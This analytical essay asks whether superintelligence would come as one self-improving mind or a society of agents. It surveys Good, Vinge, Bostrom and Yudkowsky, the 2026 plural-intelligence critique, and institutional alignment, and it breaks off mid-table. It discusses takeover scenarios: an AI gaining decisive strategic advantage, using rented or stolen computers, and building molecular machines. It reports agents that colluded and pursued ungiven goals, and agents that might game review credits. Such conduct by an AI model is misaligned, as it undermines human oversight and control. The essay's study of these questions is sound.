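# Would superintelligence arrive as one self-improving mind? The critique and the replies

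## The idea of one self-improving mind

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in the capability of artificial intelligence (AI) in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which help to build better ones still. It is driven by recursive self-improvement, in which a system improves itself or builds a better successor, which then does the same. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. It is fast if it takes months or less, and slow if it takes years or decades. Takeoff ends in superintelligence, an intellect that greatly outperforms the best human minds across a very wide range of tasks.

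In the best-known account of superintelligence, one program gets good enough at AI research to improve its own design. Each revision makes it better at the next one, until it is a single mind far more intelligent than humans. The sociologist James Evans, the theorist Benjamin Bratton and the Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas argue that intelligence is social and plural, so the single-mind picture is a mistake about what kind of thing intelligence is. Its defenders reply that one system could still improve very fast, or that millions of copies of one model would have the same effect.

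Most of the texts usually cited for the idea of a single self-improving mind describe several minds or a merger of minds, or leave the number open.

### How many minds the founding texts describe

The earliest versions of the idea refer to machines in the plural. Alan Turing said in 1951 that we should expect "the machines" to take control at some stage. Muehlhauser (2012) puts this remark near the start of his timeline of such ideas in *AI Risk & Opportunity*. The next relevant entry is from 1959, when the British statistician I. J. Good first described what he later called an intelligence explosion.

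Good's fullest remarks on the number of machines are in a short and rather playful essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He proposed starting with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense, one could probably build the equivalent of a baby, and for a little more money, a baby Newton. Its builders would educate this baby Newton, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine. At that point he expected an "explosive" development in science, far faster than any before it.

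Good's account of what follows mostly involves several machines. They would exchange information much faster than a human committee can, presumably in some kind of hierarchy, and with tight enough communication it would be "a matter of definition whether we had one machine or several". Good wanted there to be only one eventually, an oracle under the control of the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. If America and Russia built the first two, he thought, the machines would presumably meet at a summit and decide to connect themselves into one. The one mind in this essay is therefore largely a safety measure. Good brought up a single machine that improves itself only as a solution to a different problem. A selfish machine might refuse to design its own replacement, so he suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger.

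The famous argument came three years later, in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could presumably design still better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The argument describes a series of machines that begins with a single one. In his abstract, Good expected ultraintelligent machines, in the plural, to design all the later ones, and he declined to guess what principles they would use. The philosopher David Chalmers also described a series when he restated the argument, with each generation of machines creating more intelligent machines in turn.

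Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, attached the word "singularity" to the idea. In futurist writing, it means the point at which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and events become unpredictable. Vinge says in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* that he first used the word in print in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. The mathematician John von Neumann had already spoken in the 1950s of technological progress approaching "some essential singularity" in human history, though he seems to have meant ordinary progress, not a superhuman intellect.

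For a symposium that NASA sponsored, Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years and listed four ways to get there:

- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent
- large computer networks that "wake up" together with their users
- interfaces so intimate that one could reasonably call the people who use them superhuman
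- biological improvement of the human intellect

The single-mind picture covers at most the first of these routes, pure AI. Vinge grouped the network and interface routes as Intelligence Amplification and judged them very likely easier than pure AI, because the hardest development problems have already been solved in humans. He thought the Internet, treated as a combined human and machine tool, was moving fastest of the projects on his list and might bring on the singularity first.

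Vinge also doubted that a superhuman intellect would be internally unified. He distinguished "weak" superhumanity, a human-equivalent mind that runs very fast, from a "strong" kind that differs in quality. He suggested that a thousand years of high-speed dog thought might not add up to any human insight. He wrote in a parenthesis that a strongly superhuman intelligence would likely be a "Society of Mind", the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's term for a mind made up of many smaller interacting processes. Some parts could be copies or mergers of other parts, and the intelligence's self-awareness could grow or shrink to suit the problem. It is hard to say what counting minds would mean in that world. Vinge seems to have thought so too, since he expected the idea of isolated, unchanging minds to disappear.

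The inventor Ray Kurzweil includes humans in the process. In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) describes the singularity as the culmination of a merger between biological thinking and technology, after which no distinction between human and machine remains. To illustrate runaway self-improvement, he imagines a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent and a thousand times faster than today's, who use their first years to make themselves more intelligent still. He also writes that two machines, or a million, can join into one and then separate again, and can even be one and separate at the same time. Smith, in a blog post for *The Times of Israel*, quotes the sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, which still defines the singularity mainly as the expansion of human minds, millions of times over, by 2045.

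Kurzweil's forecast also shows how loosely futurists borrowed the word "singularity". In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity goes to infinity in finite time. If a quantity *x* grows exponentially, in proportion to its size, d*x*/d*t* = *kx*, then *x*(*t*) = *x*₀e^(*kt*), which is finite at every date. If it grows in proportion to the square of its size, d*x*/d*t* = *kx*², then *x*(*t*) = *x*₀/(1 − *kx*₀*t*), which reaches infinity at time 1/(*kx*₀). Kurzweil forecasts exponential growth and states plainly that the rates stay finite, though the change would look like a rupture to an unenhanced human.

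Eliezer Yudkowsky, the theorist who co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, clearly describes a single machine that improves itself. In his 2008 chapter "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", an AI rewrites its own cognitive functions, which makes it better at rewriting them, and the cycle repeats. Good's famous passage describes a machine that designs better machines. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues change the wording slightly, crediting Good with the proposal that machines would one day be smart enough "to make themselves smarter". *Why We Need Friendly AI* also describes an AI that improves the intelligence it uses to make the improvements.

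This wording places the whole gain in one mind, and it is the version of the idea that the critics target. Even people who took the intelligence explosion seriously did not all describe it this way. The LessWrong Wiki's *Intelligence explosion*, from the online community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing, returns to a chain of successors. By 2013, Yudkowsky had at least acknowledged that the matter needed an argument, giving a section of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* to whether an explosion would be local or spread over many systems.

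Nick Bostrom is the author readers most easily misread on how many minds there would be, partly because of his word "singleton". He is the Oxford philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought these ideas to a wide public. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A superintelligent machine could be a singleton, but so could a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a moral code that had spread everywhere and enforced itself.

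Bostrom wrote that a singleton "need not be monolithic" and could contain an enormous variety of independent agents with their own goals. Years earlier, in a mailing-list message, Bostrom (1998) had explained that the concept "does not imply a unity of mind". The "single" in singleton refers to one final authority in the world, which is compatible with eight billion minds or with one. He thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton of some kind.

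*Superintelligence 5*, a discussion guide to the relevant chapter, describes the book's three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human intellect does, but orders of magnitude faster. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter in kind. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform anything that exists today across many very general domains.

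Bostrom illustrated collective superintelligence with MegaEarth, an imagined planet with our technology and a million times our population. If one person in ten billion is a Newton or an Einstein, MegaEarth has 700,000 of them alive at once, and its civilisation as a whole counts as superintelligent although no individual does. If its inhabitants were linked closely enough, the collective might become a single mind, so for Bostrom the difference between many minds and one is a matter of degree, much as it was for Good half a century earlier.

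He did not think the forms equally likely or equally strong. He expected networks and organisations of humans to help other routes along more than to reach superintelligence themselves, and he suspected that one mind of higher quality could solve some problems that no number of ordinary people could. His treatment of takeoff also returns to a single system. He draws a curve showing the most advanced machine system in the world rising past the level of an individual human and then past that of humanity combined. Somewhere on the way it may pass a "crossover", after which its own work drives most of its further improvement. Many readers probably remembered this curve, forgot MegaEarth, and came away with the single-mind picture.

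### Five claims in one picture

Part of the trouble is that the picture runs together claims that have little to do with one another. There are at least five:

1. Capability comes in higher and lower degrees, so that one can rank systems and people against each other.
2. The capability sits in one system.
3. That system improves itself.
4. The improvement is fast.
5. The system ends up dominant.

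Ranking sounds like the most contentious of these, but Good's definition does not need a single scale of intelligence on which a mouse, Einstein and a machine all have a place. His ultraintelligent machine beats every person at every intellectual activity, so it ranks first however the activities are weighted, just as a decathlete who wins all ten events wins under any scoring table. If a machine is better than people at some activities and worse at others, its rank depends on the weights, and there may be no fact about which weights are right. But recursive self-improvement can begin with a machine like that, because it needs a system that is very good at AI research, even if that system is hopeless at several other activities.

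The claim that the capability sits in one system is vaguer than it looks, for the reason Good gave in 1962. Ten thousand copies of a program that share their memories every hour can be counted as one system or as ten thousand, depending on the purpose of the count. People who disagree about whether a superintelligence would be one system may therefore expect the same events.

The claim about self-improvement can also be read in two ways. The program might edit itself, in which case it stays one program, at least in the sense that a person stays one person. Or it might design a successor, which would be a separate program and might have different goals. Good worried about this second case when he imagined a selfish machine that would rather not build its replacement.

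Dominance depends on how much power one has relative to everyone else. The usual term is decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to dominate the world if it chose to. A holder might not choose to. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 and did not try to rule the world with them, though whether it could have is still debated. A faster takeoff makes dominance more likely but does not guarantee it. A six-month lead means little in a takeoff that lasts twenty years but might be decisive in one that lasts six weeks.

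A hypothetical case shows how someone could accept some of these claims and reject others. A company runs 200,000 copies of its best model as a research staff. The copies specialise, argue and check one another's work, and together they design the next model, which replaces them after about a year. Four rivals do the same and stay within a few months of the leader. After fifteen years the best systems outdo people at nearly everything, but no firm or government dominates. Anyone who expects this future accepts ranking and self-improvement (in the successor sense) but denies speed and dominance. They would also deny unity, unless they count the 200,000 copies as one mind.

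Two rival states could each build a single, tightly integrated system within a week of each other. If both systems improved themselves at great speed and each deterred the other, there would be unity and speed without dominance. A singleton, meaning a single agency at the top of the world, could also exist without an intelligence explosion, since a world republic of ordinary humans would be one.

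The founding authors held different combinations of five claims, about ranking, self-improvement, speed, unity and dominance. Good accepted the first three, did not insist on unity, and wanted an international agreement to make one machine dominant. Vinge was most confident about speed, and thought a superhuman intellect might come from a network as easily as from a single machine. Kurzweil expected humans to merge with machines, which would leave no separate system to dominate them. Yudkowsky came closest to holding all five claims, so an objection that succeeds against his version may not apply to the others. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas mainly dispute unity. If they are right, they still need to show that this affects the claims about speed or dominance.

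### The word in 2026

In the summer of 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said on a podcast that we had reached the singularity. Elon Musk had posted the same on X a few weeks before, and in May Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had spoken of standing in its "foothills", according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, which collected the replies. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, dismissed such talk as "made up". Bostrom saw the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement but noted that current systems did not go on learning, so working with one was like having a brilliant recruit who is always on the first day of the job. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, complained that none of the executives had defined the word. He tried several definitions, including Kurzweil's merger, a future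 that we can no longer see into, and Good's machine, and found that none fitted. He added that intelligence has many dimensions, with more progress on some than on others, and the Sydney professors Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter likewise denied that humans and machines are climbing a "single ladder". Marcus, Riemer and Peter were objecting to ranking intelligence on one scale, while Bostrom's reply concerned self-improvement. Much of the rest of the discussion was about whether anyone could still switch the systems off, and hardly anyone asked whether a singularity would mean the arrival of one mind.

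## The argument that intelligence is social and plural

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) had raised that question a few months earlier in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, published in the journal *Science*. They call the single-mind picture "almost certainly wrong in its most fundamental assumption". They expect the next leap in intelligence to come from a society of people and AI systems, and they think this leap has already begun.

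Evans and colleagues' piece argues from published research and reports no new experiments, so a library database's listing of it as an editorial seems right. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas all sign it as members of Paradigms of Intelligence, a Google research team, though Evans and Bratton also hold university posts. Agüera y Arcas founded the team, whose subjects include sociality, evolution and artificial life, according to Google Research's *Blaise Aguera y Arcas*. Google sells AI agents, which are systems that carry out a task over many steps by using tools and acting on the results. A forecast in which billions of agents are the natural course of events suits Google's business, which is a reason to check each step of the argument carefully but not to reject it.

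### The premises and whether the conclusion follows

The essay is short and moves quickly, so it helps to number its premises:

1. Intelligence has many dimensions and depends on relations between thinkers, so it is not one quantity that must lie either above or below the human level.
2. Human intelligence already belongs to groups, so "human level" does not describe what a lone person can do.
3. Earlier leaps in intelligence came from new social units and not from better individual brains.
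4. AI models that reason step by step do better on hard problems because they stage debates between different points of view.
5. Large language models learn from the record of human communication, so they carry the same social process into a new medium.

Evans and colleagues conclude that the next leap in intelligence will also be social. They expect intelligence to grow the way a city does, as eight billion humans interact with hundreds of billions, and eventually trillions, of AI agents.

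The premise about dimensions is conceptual. Evans and colleagues say that intelligence is like this "by its nature", so no experiment could overturn the premise. Psychologists can measure whether different abilities rise and fall together, but that is a separate question. On that question, one of the essay's own references is a little awkward for its case. The essay cites a 2010 study by Anita Woolley and colleagues to support the claim that intelligence comes from the interaction of distinct perspectives, but the study found that a single general factor predicted how well human groups did across a range of tasks. The premise also doesn't refute Good's argument, which doesn't depend on a single scale.

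The premise about "human level" mixes a fact with a choice of words. The fact is that nobody could rebuild modern knowledge alone. But an individual can have an ability that came from many others. A chess grandmaster learns from coaches, rivals and several centuries of recorded games, but plays alone. An AI could likewise learn everything it knows from other minds and still think by itself.

The argument depends mostly on its historical premise, which is empirical. Evans and colleagues say that primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups, that language let each generation build on the last, and that writing, law and bureaucracy then moved social intelligence into lasting institutions. Their best example is a Sumerian scribe who ran a grain accounting system without understanding what it did for the economy. They write that the system was "functionally more intelligent than he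 was".

Even if Evans and colleagues have the history right, it might not repeat itself. Until now nobody could enlarge a brain or copy what it had learned, so organising more people was the only quick way to get more thinking done. With software, developers can do both. Evans and colleagues say their forecast holds "if" AI development follows the path of earlier transitions, but they do little to show that it will.

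The premise about internal debate is empirical as well. It rests on experiments in which Kim and colleagues, including Evans and Agüera y Arcas, found a "society of thought" in the written reasoning of AI models. If the finding is right, one model can hold the debate on its own. The essay acknowledges this, describing good reasoning as social "even when it occurs within a single mind". Defenders of the single-mind picture can accept it too, if they add that the self-improving mind will argue with itself a lot.

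Few people dispute that language models learn from human writing. Evans and colleagues go further, arguing that the models acquire social intelligence from it, not abstract reasoning. Some readers will doubt that the two can be separated so neatly, since that writing includes a great many proofs and computer programs.

So the conclusion does not strictly follow. The premises make a social route to greater intelligence plausible, and perhaps likelier than a solitary one, but they are far too weak to support "almost certainly". They also do not rule out rapid growth or dominance by one party. A society of a trillion agents could double its abilities in a month, and a firm that owned most of the agents could dominate everyone else. Evans and colleagues do not claim otherwise. They say that the "explosion" is already here, in the debates inside reasoning models and in everyday work with AI. This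 is a much looser use of the term than Good's, which referred to machines that design better machines.

### Earlier versions of the critique

Other writers had reached similar conclusions by different routes, and some of them supply steps that the 2026 essay lacks.

Marvin Minsky's 1986 book *The Society of Mind* describes a single mind as a society of simple processes. When a child stacks blocks, in his example, a process for building calls on simpler processes for finding, grasping and placing a block. None of them understands anything, and the intelligence lies in how they work together. Minsky also argued that no single principle explains a mind, so AI researchers should stop looking for one. His argument supports variety among the parts of a mind, but it doesn't count against a single superintelligent mind, and Vinge borrowed the phrase "society of mind" to describe the inside of one.

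In *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out*, a reply to Chalmers, the cybernetics researcher Francis Heylighen (2012) argued that intelligence depends on a rich exchange with the outside world through senses and movement, so a closed system could never become superintelligent by thinking alone. He proposed that superhuman intelligence can emerge only in a self-organising network of humans, computers and other technologies, which he called the Global Brain. His argument is strong against a program that improves itself in isolation. It is much weaker as an argument that only a network could become superintelligent, because a single mind could have extensive contact with the world through millions of cameras, laboratory instruments and users.

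François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, started from much the same view and argued in his 2017 essay "The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion" that AI would not improve itself explosively. He described the brain as one part of a larger system that includes the body, the environment, other people and culture, and argued that most human intelligence sits outside the brain, in civilisation. He said that people with exceptional IQs do not gain exceptional power over their circumstances, and he thought an AI with a superhuman brain would run into the same limits. He added that civilisation has long been improving its own intelligence and that its progress has been roughly linear.

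In the AI Podcast interview *François Chollet*, Chollet granted that recursive self-improvement is real but said that it does not usually explode, because improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck. Evans and colleagues have no equivalent argument to connect "intelligence is social" to "takeoff will be slow".

Yudkowsky answered Chollet point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), written for his institute, MIRI. He agreed that any mind needs some experience of the world, but saw no reason why it should need a lot or take decades to gather it. His main example was the board game Go. Human players had recorded a vast number of games and passed their knowledge from master to pupil, which is the kind of external intelligence Chollet had in mind. The program AlphaGo Zero surpassed all of that knowledge in three days by playing against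 itself. Yudkowsky also said that smart agents look for ways around bottlenecks and often succeed, and that this is why the world economy has kept growing exponentially.

The Go example shows that a machine can sometimes do without the accumulated knowledge of a civilisation. But Go has fixed rules, a clear winner and games that take almost no time or money to play, and a drug trial has none of these. Chollet's position is most convincing where feedback from the world is slow or expensive, and Yudkowsky's where a computer can check the answer.

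Veitas and Weinbaum (2014), in *A World of Views*, consider whether plurality would be good for us. They prefer the term "intelligence expansion", which covers gradual growth as well as sudden bursts. They treat society as a kind of organism whose character depends much more on how its members interact than on what they are like. Its intelligence grows through a feedback loop. Farming, for example, gave people a reliable food supply, so settlements grew, and larger settlements brought new problems of storage, waste and trade among strangers. Solving those problems produced knowledge that let settlements grow further.

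Veitas and Weinbaum worry that the same loop makes society fragile. Dense connections let a local failure spread across the world, as when a falling share price leads traders to sell, which pushes the price down again. They propose diversity as the remedy, modeled on biological evolution, in which a huge number of experiments take place, each failure does little damage and the rare success spreads widely. This is a reason to want a plural future, but it doesn't show that one is likely. The remedy also works only if the members of the society differ. If most of a trillion agents were copies of five or six models, a flaw in one model would appear in hundreds of billions of agents.

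*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) makes the most radical claim, that a large model is not a mind of any kind. It classes large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. A market price condenses what many people know about production into one number, which a buyer can use without understanding any of it. A large model similarly condenses an enormous body of text, losing detail in the process. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is indirectly dealing with thousands of earlier applicants. If that is all a model is, the question of whether it will become one mind or many does not apply to it, just as it does not apply to a library. *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) restates this view and says that the singularity, properly understood, began two centuries ago with the Industrial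 Revolution.

Evans co-wrote the 2025 article, which is in tension with the essay he published a year later. The article calls it "fundamentally misconceived" to discuss large models as intelligent agents, while the essay describes agents that delegate, argue and copy themselves, and calls them minds. The two overlap to some extent, since Farrell and colleagues had already suggested building society-like groups of models that debate each other, and they allowed that more agent-like systems might arrive one day. They thought such systems were a distant prospect, but that judgement now looks mistaken. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, points to agents that form hypotheses, test them in experimental biology and operate scientific instruments. The comparison with markets and libraries still explains where much of a model's knowledge comes from, but it explains less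 of what an agent does with that knowledge.

### Collective stupidity

Every version of the social argument draws on the successes of human groups. The network scientist Petter Holme, in *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, objects that groups can also be stupid together. Holme calls Evans and his colleagues his role models and describes his blog post as friendly chatter, but the objection is serious. Human knowledge has grown because collective intelligence has, until now, outweighed collective stupidity. If the two now balance, as they may, people and AI agents would both face what he calls a wall of stupidity, and adding more agents would not get anyone over it.

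Holme offers the falling returns on academic research as a sign that collective intelligence does not scale well. He does not claim to know that it hits a wall, and would like researchers to find out before going further. He also distrusts arguments from human society to societies of agents, though he admits he has just made one. Commercial pressure might soon make AI agents quite unlike people, and the analogy would then be useless. He also hopes the field will not become like fusion energy and quantum computing, where he thinks vested interests make promises of imminent breakthroughs hard to trust.

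The objection weakens the historical premise most. A list of leaps produced by new social units cannot show how often groups got stuck or went backwards. Farrell and colleagues describe one such failure. Before 2008, central banks reduced the financial economy to a few key variables. It looked stable while trouble built up in a housing market the banks paid little attention to. A central bank holds more knowledge than any of its staff, as the Sumerian grain system did, but it can still miss a crisis.

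Societies of agents could be more prone to this than human ones. Törnberg points out that agents which look separate may share a model, training data and systematic errors, so their agreement is weak evidence. If each reviewer misses one serious flaw in ten, three independent reviewers will all miss the same flaw about once in a thousand cases, while three copies with identical blind spots will all miss it once in ten. Rapid communication can also spread an early mistake before anyone has checked it.

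None of this supports the single-mind view, since a solitary mind also has blind spots and no other minds to notice them. A group of agents can also be dangerous because it works well. Törnberg describes a July 2026 case in which agents that were supposed to work in isolation began to cooperate, did better than they probably could have alone, and used some of that cooperation to pursue goals nobody had given them.

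### Centaurs, forks and institutional alignment

Evans and colleagues want developers to build better societies of agents as well as better agents. Some members of these societies will be "centaurs", their word for actors made up of humans and AIs. One person may direct many agents, one AI may serve many people, or many of each may work in shifting groups. The same person could move in and out of several of these arrangements in a day.

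Agents can also fork, or split into copies. An agent with a hard task can give each copy a different part of the work and then recombine the results. Evans and colleagues imagine that an agent might set up an internal debate, and that a participant stuck on a smaller problem might set up another debate beneath it. Each debate would disappear once its problem was solved. They see early signs of this in OpenClaw, an open-source platform for agents that persist on a computer, and in Moltbook, a social network for agents. An agent that splits into a thousand copies and later recombines could be counted as a society or as a single mind, a choice that Good called a matter of definition.

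Evans and colleagues think designers of AI reasoning systems should learn from a century of research on human teams. Social scientists have studied how group size, hierarchy, specialised roles and rules for disagreement affect results, but hardly anyone has applied the findings to AI reasoning. Evans and colleagues compare the single conversation that today's models produce to the transcript of a town hall meeting. They would like several lines of discussion to run in parallel, with devil's advocates built in.

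Evans and colleagues' most ambitious proposal is institutional alignment. Alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, and the main method has been reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026) describes the usual process. Developers train a model on a broad body of text, human annotators rank its outputs, and developers train a second model on those rankings to supply rewards. Evans and colleagues compare this to a parent correcting a child, and say that such a two-party relationship cannot scale to billions of agents.

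Developers apply RLHF to a model, not to each agent that runs on it, so a billion agents built on ten models need ten rounds of training. The complaint is therefore wrong as stated. But human supervision of everything those agents go on to do to one another does not scale. Correcting a model's answers one at a time may reveal little about how a million copies will behave in a market, and Evans and colleagues are probably right on that narrower point.

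Their alternative relies on roles and checks. A courtroom works because "judge", "attorney" and "jury" are well-defined roles, so it does not depend on everyone being virtuous. Evans and colleagues want equivalent roles for AI agents. Governments would have their own AI systems, with explicit values such as equity and due process, to check the systems of companies and of other branches of government. A labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring algorithm for discrimination, and a court's AI might examine an executive agency's risk assessments. Otherwise, they warn, the US Securities and Exchange Commission will have to rely on business school graduates with Excel spreadsheets to detect collusion between AI trading platforms. Humans would always hold some of the roles, and no concentration of intelligence, human or artificial, would regulate itself.

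Other researchers have tried to say what such institutions would contain:

- *Institutional AI* (2026) sets out three components: a way to monitor what agents do, a procedure for deciding whether they have broken a rule, and a schedule of penalties. Developers could then train models on the behaviour that emerges under those rules.
- *Governance by Design* (2026) lists sixteen institutions, grouped by four functions that the sociologist Talcott Parsons thought every society must perform, and predicts characteristic failures wherever a function lacks coverage.
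- Törnberg derives seven principles from social science, including authority that others can contest, independent judgement and human control over the purposes of the whole.

Törnberg also gives the example of a scientific journal for AI agents. Agents can produce papers far faster than anyone can review them, so the people or organisations running the agents would have to earn credits by supplying adequate reviews and editorial decisions, and spend those credits to submit papers. He notes that agents might collude or write superficial reviews to collect the credits, so the journal would need to check the reviews too.

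Törnberg disagrees with Evans and colleagues, who write that an agent's identity matters less than whether it can fill its role. He thinks identity matters a good deal, because agents can be copied or replaced, which weakens the reputations that keep human institutions honest. He wants every agent to be traceable to a responsible person or organisation, with a record of the model behind it. Identity matters in a courtroom, for example, because if the judge, attorneys and jury were copies of one model, every role would be filled but the trial would still be close to worthless. So would an audit by a government auditor built on the model it was auditing.

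It is too early to say whether institutional alignment works. Törnberg treats his principles as hypotheses and proposes to test them by placing matched populations of agents under different rules and comparing what they do.

### Preparing for a technology that may never exist

Evans and colleagues end by arguing that the idea of a "monolithic singularity" leads to "policies aimed at preventing a technology that may never exist". They would rather see the effort go into the norms and institutions of a society of humans and AIs.

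They name no policy they would drop, so the charge is hard to assess. Many of the most likely candidates do not depend on the number of minds. Requiring developers to test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, and to protect it from theft, makes sense whether the model will run as one system or as ten million agents. "May never exist" is also a weak objection to a precaution, since people insure houses that will probably never burn down.

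A takeoff is hard to handle mainly because of its speed. If one lasted a few months, governments would have very little time to react, however many systems were involved. In August 2026, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reported on technology leaders who believed the singularity had begun, and defined it as the moment when machines start to accelerate their own evolution. That definition does not specify how many machines there are. Yudkowsky had already argued in MIRI's 2017 reply to Chollet that it "matters little" whether one imagines a hundred agents or a single agency, provided that the whole behaves from outside as if it had coherent goals.

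That proviso matters, because trillions of agents with rival owners might have no coherent goals at all. They could still be dangerous, but in ways that call for different precautions, since there might be nobody in charge of them and no single developer who could be ordered to switch them off. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) considers this kind of case. It suggests that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as broadly capable as a person, may first appear as a "patchwork" of narrower agents with complementary skills, none of them generally intelligent alone. A regulator who tested each agent separately could miss the arrival of AGI. Here Evans and colleagues have a point, since rules written for one powerful system might not cover the patchwork.

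But their programme needs time more than most. Courts, audit offices and securities regulators took generations to develop, and people corrected them after failures that unfolded slowly enough to study. Institutions for agents would have to be working before a fast takeoff began, so anyone who accepts the plural view has at least as much reason as Yudkowsky to care how fast a takeoff would be.

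## The argument that one system could improve itself very fast

For thousands of years people have used good ideas to produce more food, more people and better tools, but they have never been able to use any of these gains to build better brains. An AI could use the results of its thinking to get faster hardware or improve its own design, and then think better still. Yudkowsky (2013) argued in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that, because of this difference, AI would probably grow much faster than any human economy has, and that the growth would probably begin in one system.

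### Returns on reinvested thinking

Yudkowsky's central quantity is the return on cognitive reinvestment, which is how much extra thinking power a system gains when it uses its existing thinking power to improve itself. He illustrated why the size of this return matters with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. The key number for a reactor is *k*, the average number of new neutrons that result from each neutron. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows exponentially if it is above 1. Fermi ran his reactor at *k* = 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes until he shut it down.

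The output grew that slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came late from the decay of fission products. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a *k* of 1.0006, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Although Yudkowsky cautioned that uranium is not evidence about AI, the example is useful because it separates how much each round of reinvestment returns from how long the round takes. An AI that improves itself through software it can test within an hour has much shorter rounds than one that has to wait for a chip factory.

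Short rounds matter because gains compound. An investment that returns 0.1% an hour grows more than 6,000-fold in a year if the owner keeps reinvesting, far more than an investment that returns a hundredfold in a year. Yudkowsky therefore expected an AI to start by improving its own code and using computers it could rent or steal. He accepted that improvements to the code would eventually run out, but his argument holds only if they last until the system is clever enough to get better hardware quickly.

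If returns are poor, the process soon stalls. Suppose the gain from a million units of work is only the base-10 logarithm of the work, which is 6. Reinvesting those 6 units raises the gain to about 6.000003, and further rounds add almost nothing. If *k* is slightly above 1, AIs join the world economy and growth speeds up gradually, a view that Yudkowsky attributed to the economist Robin Hanson. If *k* is well above 1 and the rounds are short, there is an intelligence explosion.

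In Yudkowsky's illustration of an intelligence explosion, the AI works out how proteins fold, orders custom DNA from online laboratories, and uses the resulting proteins to build molecular machines and then much faster processors. In 2020 AlphaFold 2, a specialised program from DeepMind, largely solved the prediction of single protein structures, but no explosion followed. This suggests that abilities Yudkowsky expected to find together in a very powerful AI can be developed separately, in programs that are no use for anything else, though it doesn't refute the argument about returns.

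### What the chimpanzee comparison supports

Nobody has observed a mind improving itself over a long period, so Yudkowsky looked for evidence in how natural selection improved minds. A human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same anatomy, apart from a larger prefrontal cortex and an unknown number of smaller changes. These fairly modest differences enabled humans to travel to the Moon, whereas chimpanzees use simple tools such as sticks to fish for termites.

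Yudkowsky drew two conclusions about diminishing returns from human evolution. Human ancestors did not need brains a hundred times larger, so it can't be a general law that each step up in ability takes exponentially more hardware. The steps also did not take longer and longer. Getting from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*.

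He also argued from the energy use of the human brain, which is about a fifth of the body's total. A mutation might let the brain do the same work on 19% instead of 20%. If extra thinking were worth little to the animal, natural selection would then favour a smaller brain that did the same amount of thinking with less energy. Hominid brains grew instead, so better wiring must have made additional brain tissue more valuable, much as cheaper electric light can lead people to spend more on lighting. If AI works the same way, better software will make additional hardware more valuable, and the two kinds of improvement will reinforce each other.

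Natural selection is also a very inefficient way to design things. It cannot plan ahead, and a mutation with a 3% advantage takes about 875 generations to spread through a population of half a million. Yudkowsky argued that if such a process could get from ape to human without slowing down, engineers who can plan should be able to do the same. A system that does its own engineering should then speed up, because each improvement makes it better at engineering. He expected any particular system either to stall without outside help or to start improving rapidly, with only a narrow range in between.

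The evidence doesn't justify as much confidence as Yudkowsky placed in it. It comes from one lineage, and he conceded that selection for intelligence probably intensified along the way, so equal stretches of time may have involved very different amounts of selection pressure. Humans are also far more numerous than chimpanzees and can talk to each other, so the Moon landing does not measure what one human brain can do. Culture, the main rival explanation of human success, could also have been a one-time gain that an AI cannot repeat. Yudkowsky replied that a species as young as ours has probably not passed every important threshold, and that humans might be only 1% of the way over the threshold for sharing knowledge. That is a good reason not to rule out further leaps, but it doesn't tell us whether the next one lies just above human level or far beyond it.

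A larger problem is that chimpanzees did not design humans. The comparison between them suggests that small changes to a brain can have large effects, but not that a better brain is better at finding the next change, which recursive self-improvement also requires.

### Bostrom's ratio

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom expressed the speed of a takeoff as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

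Optimization power is the amount of design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the amount of effort needed for the next unit of improvement.

Suppose a system does all its own design work, so that its effort is proportional to its capability, and suppose its capability takes 18 months to double for the first time. What happens after that depends entirely on recalcitrance:

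| As capability grows, recalcitrance | The second doubling takes | A thousandfold gain takes |
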